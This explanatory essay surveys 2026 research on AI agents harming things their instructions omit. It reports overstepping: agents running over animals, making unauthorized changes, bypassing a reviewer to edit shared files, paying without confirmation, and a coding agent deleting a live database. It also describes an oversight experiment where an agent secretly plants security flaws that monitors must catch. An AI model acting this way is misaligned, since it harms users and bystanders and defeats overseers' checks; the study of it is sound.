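The farm agent could mislead the town in a similar way. Suppose it drains the wetland and tops up the wells from a distant reservoir. Residents see normal water levels and believe the aquifer is sound while the clay beneath them compacts. Draining the wetland also destroys evidence, because nobody can run a tracer test there once the marsh is gone. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a related risk that agents reorganizing archives may affect what people can still find and understand in them.

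Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human behaviours by hand, and their robot avoids causing false beliefs only when those beliefs would reduce the person's reward. They also find it difficult to represent people whose goal is to learn something. A hydrologist who wants to know whether the wetland feeds the wells has such a goal. An agent using their method might therefore leave residents able to draw water today but destroy the hydrologist's only chance to learn where the water comes from.

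## How do today's AI agents treat things their instructions do not mention?

Many AI agents in use in 2026 are language models that take written instructions and act through software, for example by editing files or sending email. Their instructions serve as the proxy objective and leave out almost everything the agents could damage. Usually the agents have no impact penalty to make up for the omissions. But a language model's training data includes text about wetlands, pigs and backups, so the model can often recognize the value of things its instructions leave out. Several tests published in 2026 measure whether agents take that value into account when they act.

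### Driving around the animals

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine language models in charge of tractors on a simulated farm. Each model had to bring corn to a barn across a pasture with nine farm animals, nine wild animals, hay bales and rocks. When something blocked a tractor, the game paused, named the obstacle and let the model drive over it, swerve around it or leave the pasture. Swerving usually used 2 units of fuel, but about a fifth of the time it used none. Driving over an animal or a bale used no fuel, while hitting a rock used 10.

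The instructions never mentioned animals. One version told the models that their crew would be scored on deliveries, teamwork and morality, but did not define morality. A neutral version left out morality. The table shows how often each model drove over an animal in its path.

| Model | Instructions mention morality | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
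| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8% when the instructions mentioned morality, but its neutral run wasn't comparable. Every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they all understood the controls and the prices. The last two models in the table cannot reason before they answer. When the researchers switched off Claude Haiku's reasoning, its rate rose from 4.5% to 94.3%.

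Under the neutral instructions, DeepSeek considered that it might be supposed to avoid animals, then noted that "the briefing doesn't mention any penalty" and drove over the pig. This is the same failure as with the wetland's flood storage, where the agent can predict the harm but its objective doesn't count it. No tractor ran out of fuel, although the models had no guarantee of this when they chose. GPT-5.6 Terra brought in the most corn while killing only three animals in 712 encounters.

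The researchers also varied how much fuel swerving used. Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 17% of animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8. An agent with a fixed penalty strength λ would spare every animal up to a certain amount of fuel and none above it, so no single λ describes this behaviour.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Removing four bullet points about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, cut Sonnet's rate from about 18% to 3% and Gemini's from 39% to 4%. Gemini's rate was also low when harmless filler of the same length replaced the bullet points. In a separate run, telling Sonnet that the score included its treatment of animals reduced its rate from 19% to 0.6%.

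The results were worse for things that nobody obviously owned or needed. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues suspect the models were partly protecting the farm's property, though some of the wild animals could also count as pests. Hay is useful on a farm, but the instructions said flattening it was free, and eight of the nine models flattened at least 70% of the bales even when the instructions mentioned morality.

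Every model also took corn from the neighbour's field, and mentioning morality made no significant difference to how much. The game paused at each animal but not at the neighbour's fence. An agent draining a wetland would be in a similar position, because nobody would stop it at the first ditch to tell it what was about to be lost. Of the four models that took both this test and an earlier one, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on the farm, although it had done best in the earlier test, which measured whether models raise an animal-welfare problem unprompted while booking travel.

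### Damage in work that looks finished

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data. The user sees that the task is done and may never look for the damage.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this kind of damage in 11 leading models on 201 simulated office tasks. The models made changes the user hadn't authorized in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but unambiguous tasks with structural traps still led to damage 8.4% of the time. The test counts any change outside the user's authorization, so nobody has to know what the altered record was for. This is possible because a simulated office stores its complete state, whereas no instrument can record the complete state of a marsh.

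*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) gave agents 365 tasks in which someone wrongly blamed a correct piece of work. In some tasks, the agent could not reach the facts that would refute the complaint, but the files recorded why the work had been done that way. Agents damaged work they had just finished more often than work supported by saved evidence. A written reason may therefore help protect something whose function an agent can't check, but only if someone knows the reason and records it.

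Outside tests, agents have also deleted things that were in use. In March 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, published an account of losing its database while using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what already exists. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform began duplicating infrastructure he already had. Grigorev asked the agent to remove the duplicates. The agent loaded the old file, which listed the live platform, and proposed destroying everything through Terraform because that would be cleaner. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he didn't stop it. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon restored the data about a day later.

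The agent had a legitimate instruction to delete things but was wrong about which things were spare. A heavier penalty on deleting live data would not have helped if the agent believed it was deleting copies. Asking for permission didn't help either, because Grigorev shared the mistake.

### Labels for what a tool does

Agents might cause less damage if every tool's description included what the tool changes. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office to test this with small models. Each tool has a hidden label for one of four effects: computing something, reading data, making a change that someone can correct later, or doing something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because people will have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. A program replays the agent's actions and checks, among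 other things, whether the agent got the user's confirmation before each irreversible one.

The instructions required the models to ask for confirmation before taking irreversible actions. Even so, the small model Qwen3-4B took 94 such actions without confirmation in 498 tasks, and it changed unrelated records in 10% of the tasks. After training on examples that followed the rules, it solved 99.4% of these tasks without a violation.

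The habit only partly carried over to an online shop with unfamiliar tools. There the original model took 7 unconfirmed irreversible actions in 547 tasks, while trained versions took between 24 and 37. Some paid for an item without asking, then paid again when the user objected to the wording of the answer. The researchers conclude that training had tied the habit to the office tools' names. When they added each tool's effects to its description and varied the names during training, the count fell only from 24 to 19.

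Labels also depend on what the toolmaker knows. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools in which effect labels were common but too coarse to specify exactly what a tool does. On the farm, a ditch-digging tool might be labeled as changing one field, and an agent that followed the label perfectly would still have no information about the aquifer.

### Favours that break another team's software

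An agent can also cause damage by helping someone else. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate tasks in shared software. Alice's task requires a change to a file that only Bob can edit. She is supposed to send her request to a reviewer, but the reviewer stops responding. Bob has permission to edit his own file, so he can make the change for her without a review. Other teams, which take no part in the conversation, may rely on the same file.

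In half of the tasks, the obvious change breaks another team's service. In one, Alice's service needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, and Bob raises the limit for everyone from 100 to 1,000. The careful solution is a separate limit for Alice's service. Each of these tasks had a careful solution, but the visible tests still passed after a harmful change, so the agents didn't see the damage.

Across four models, the agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs, and 43.7% of the favours on the dangerous tasks harmed another team. The share was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but reached 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers then tried several remedies on GPT-6 Luna, testing each on 200 dangerous tasks. The last two columns below combine their rates.

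| Remedy | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Safe favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 43 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 54 |
| List of recently edited files after a failure | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 | 61 |
| Exact code that caused the failure | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 69 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. It also discouraged some harmless help, including a change to how long one service kept its logs, but safe favours still became more common overall. Agents in the penalty group also received repeated feedback about harm, so the experiment can't separate the penalty's effect from the feedback's. Precise feedback without a penalty prevented nearly as much harm and allowed more help.

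Both remedies relied on tests that the researchers had written for the absent teams' services. If a service had no test, breaking it would have brought no penalty or feedback. The careful solutions don't have this weakness, because a separate limit for Alice's service leaves every other user of the file unaffected, including users Bob has never heard of. Holding the water table steady similarly protects functions that nobody has identified.

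Choudhury and colleagues also told the agents to edit only what their own tasks required. This ended the favours but left Alice unable to finish her tasks. In another comparison, keeping the reviewer available throughout also ended the favours, and Alice completed 93% of tasks, up from 54%.

### Fisheries and knowledge from training

Other tests give agents a shared resource that renews itself, so taking less now leaves more to harvest later. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) summarizes the results of GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which groups of agents share resources such as a fishery or a pasture. Only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and most failures occurred because the agents could not work out the long-term consequences of taking more.

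In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules could penalize large catches or remove an agent from the group. In the harshest setting, where fishing could not support all five agents, they drafted rules that would have saved the group, including rules to remove members, but voted them down. *Draining the Energy Commons* measures how far and for how long agents push a reserve below the level at which it refills fastest. A town could track an aquifer in the same way if it knew how fast the aquifer refills at different levels.

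Each of these tests measures whether agents act on a value that they know or could work out. Claude Haiku noted that a pig is a living creature, and the agents in the fishery knew that they depended on the fish. Replacing the animals in HarvestBench with a peat wetland wouldn't change this, because the models have read about peat too.

To test whether agents protect resources whose value they don't know, researchers would need to invent a resource whose function appears in neither the training data nor the instructions, then see whether agents leave it alone. The experiment with Alice and Bob comes closest, since the agents get no warning about the other teams' needs, but those needs are ordinary enough that a careful programmer would expect them.

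### The dial that jumps

A penalty could make an agent act on a value that its instructions omit, but the designer would have to choose the penalty strength λ. Armstrong and Levinstein warned in 2015 that lowering λ from a high value until the agent becomes useful may be unsafe. A designer might lower λ a million times without any result, and the next reduction could skip the safe range and make the agent dangerous.

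The farm agent started repairing its irrigation when λ fell below 4 and drained the wetland only when λ fell below 1.5, which left a wide safe range. Draining brings a reward of 0.3, and if the agent's model omits the source of the aquifer's water, the measured impact of draining can fall to 0.1. The agent then drains the wetland as soon as λ is below 3. If a designer lowers λ from 5 to 2.5 in one step, the agent goes from doing nothing to draining the wetland.

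Smaller steps would help here because a safe range still exists. But suppose repairing the irrigation brought a reward of 0.2 and had a measured impact of 0.1. The agent would then start repairs only once the penalty weight fell below 2, after it had already drained the wetland. The method works only if useful actions bring more reward per unit of measured impact than harmful ones, and an incomplete model makes this ratio look better for harmful actions.

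Armstrong and Levinstein also argue that there may be no safe setting for a powerful AI. If it does anything noticeable, people may report and discuss it, which could affect economic policy or later AI development. The AI might then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

### A dial that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* removes the need to choose λ in advance. Its method scores each possible action as

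U(s, a) − λₜ · Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is, each qᵢ is an evaluator's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. With a fixed λ and the agent's auxiliary abilities as the scores, this would be AUP without its scale.

After each action, someone reports the harm as a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, and the program updates λ:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

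Here α is the rate of harm the designer is willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one fully harmful action, so λ stays level when one action in 20 is fully harmful and the rest are harmless.

The paper proves that after n actions, the average loss is at most

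α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value at which the agent always chooses the default. The proof uses the fact that λ can never rise above λ̄ + η, because at λ̄ the agent stops doing harm and λ starts to fall. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 4, the limit in this example is 46% after 100 actions, 9.1% after 1,000 and 5.4% after 10,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

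The guarantee requires the default action to be harmless, and doing nothing at a dam during a storm isn't. It also requires every other action to receive a penalty above zero. The λ needed to prevent all harm is at most B/κ, where B is the largest gain from departing from the default and κ is the smallest penalty on a harmful action. If draining gains 0.3 and the evaluators' penalty is 0.1, λ has to reach 3. If the penalty is 0.01, λ has to reach 30, and if there is no penalty, no λ is high enough.

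The paper tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten smaller models each scored the solutions after seeing four random files from the project. Always choosing the most thorough solution solved 29.0% of the problems but introduced a flaw in 55.0%, while always choosing the quickest solved 12.0% and introduced none. With α at 5%, the method solved 14.3% and introduced flaws in 5.0%, so it closely met its target but was only slightly more useful than the default at that setting.

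Another experiment used a small simulated landscape with eight species, which were plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. The agent had to reach a goal, and it harmed any wildlife in the cells it entered. The paper compared the method with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2, on one summer map and one winter map:

| Season | Harm, fixed λ | Harm, adjusted λ | Cells visited, fixed λ | Cells visited, adjusted λ |
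|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 88 | 61 | 34 | 24 |
| Winter | 19 | 55 | 19 | 36 |

The adjusted agent was more careful in summer and explored more in winter, which the paper describes as the right balance. Over longer runs with similar rates of harmful steps, it also earned more reward, 70 against 62. But on these two maps it did slightly more harm in total, 116 against 107, and its λ depended only on how often a step harmed wildlife, regardless of how much. An already sparse population may also be the least able to survive further losses.

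The guarantee covers an average over many actions, and the paper says the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. If a town loses its only wetland, a higher λ afterwards might protect other places, but it wouldn't bring the wetland back.

### When nobody sees the damage

Calibration can make things worse if nobody notices the damage. When every reported loss is zero, the program lowers λ by ηα after each action. Suppose the farm agent starts with λ at 4 and drains the wetland when λ falls below 3. With the same settings as before, that takes just over 200 uneventful actions. If nobody connects the falling wells with the drained land, λ keeps falling. An evaluator that correctly objects to the draining only delays it, because any fixed objection eventually counts for less than the gain. A designer could set a minimum for λ, but would have to choose it without a measured loss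 as a guide.

Partial monitoring weakens the protection proportionally. If inspectors notice a random fifth of the harmful actions, the program can hold the reported rate at 5% while the true rate is about 25%. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends its guarantee to reports with errors, but if some harm always goes unreported, the error is systematic and the extended limit can exceed 100%.

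The paper also adds D/n to the limit if a report can take up to D steps to arrive. An agent that makes one decision a day might pump from an aquifer for 30 years before the ground sinks, so D would be about 11,000. The limit would then stay above 100%, and so guarantee nothing, for more than 31 years.

Repairing damage also depends on noticing it. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) study how an agent should repair harm it has caused on a computer, assuming that a separate program has already detected the harm. They also collected 1,130 comparisons of repair plans, in which people tended to prefer quick, targeted repairs to thorough, long-term ones. A town whose wells were failing might likewise choose a new water main over restoring the marsh.
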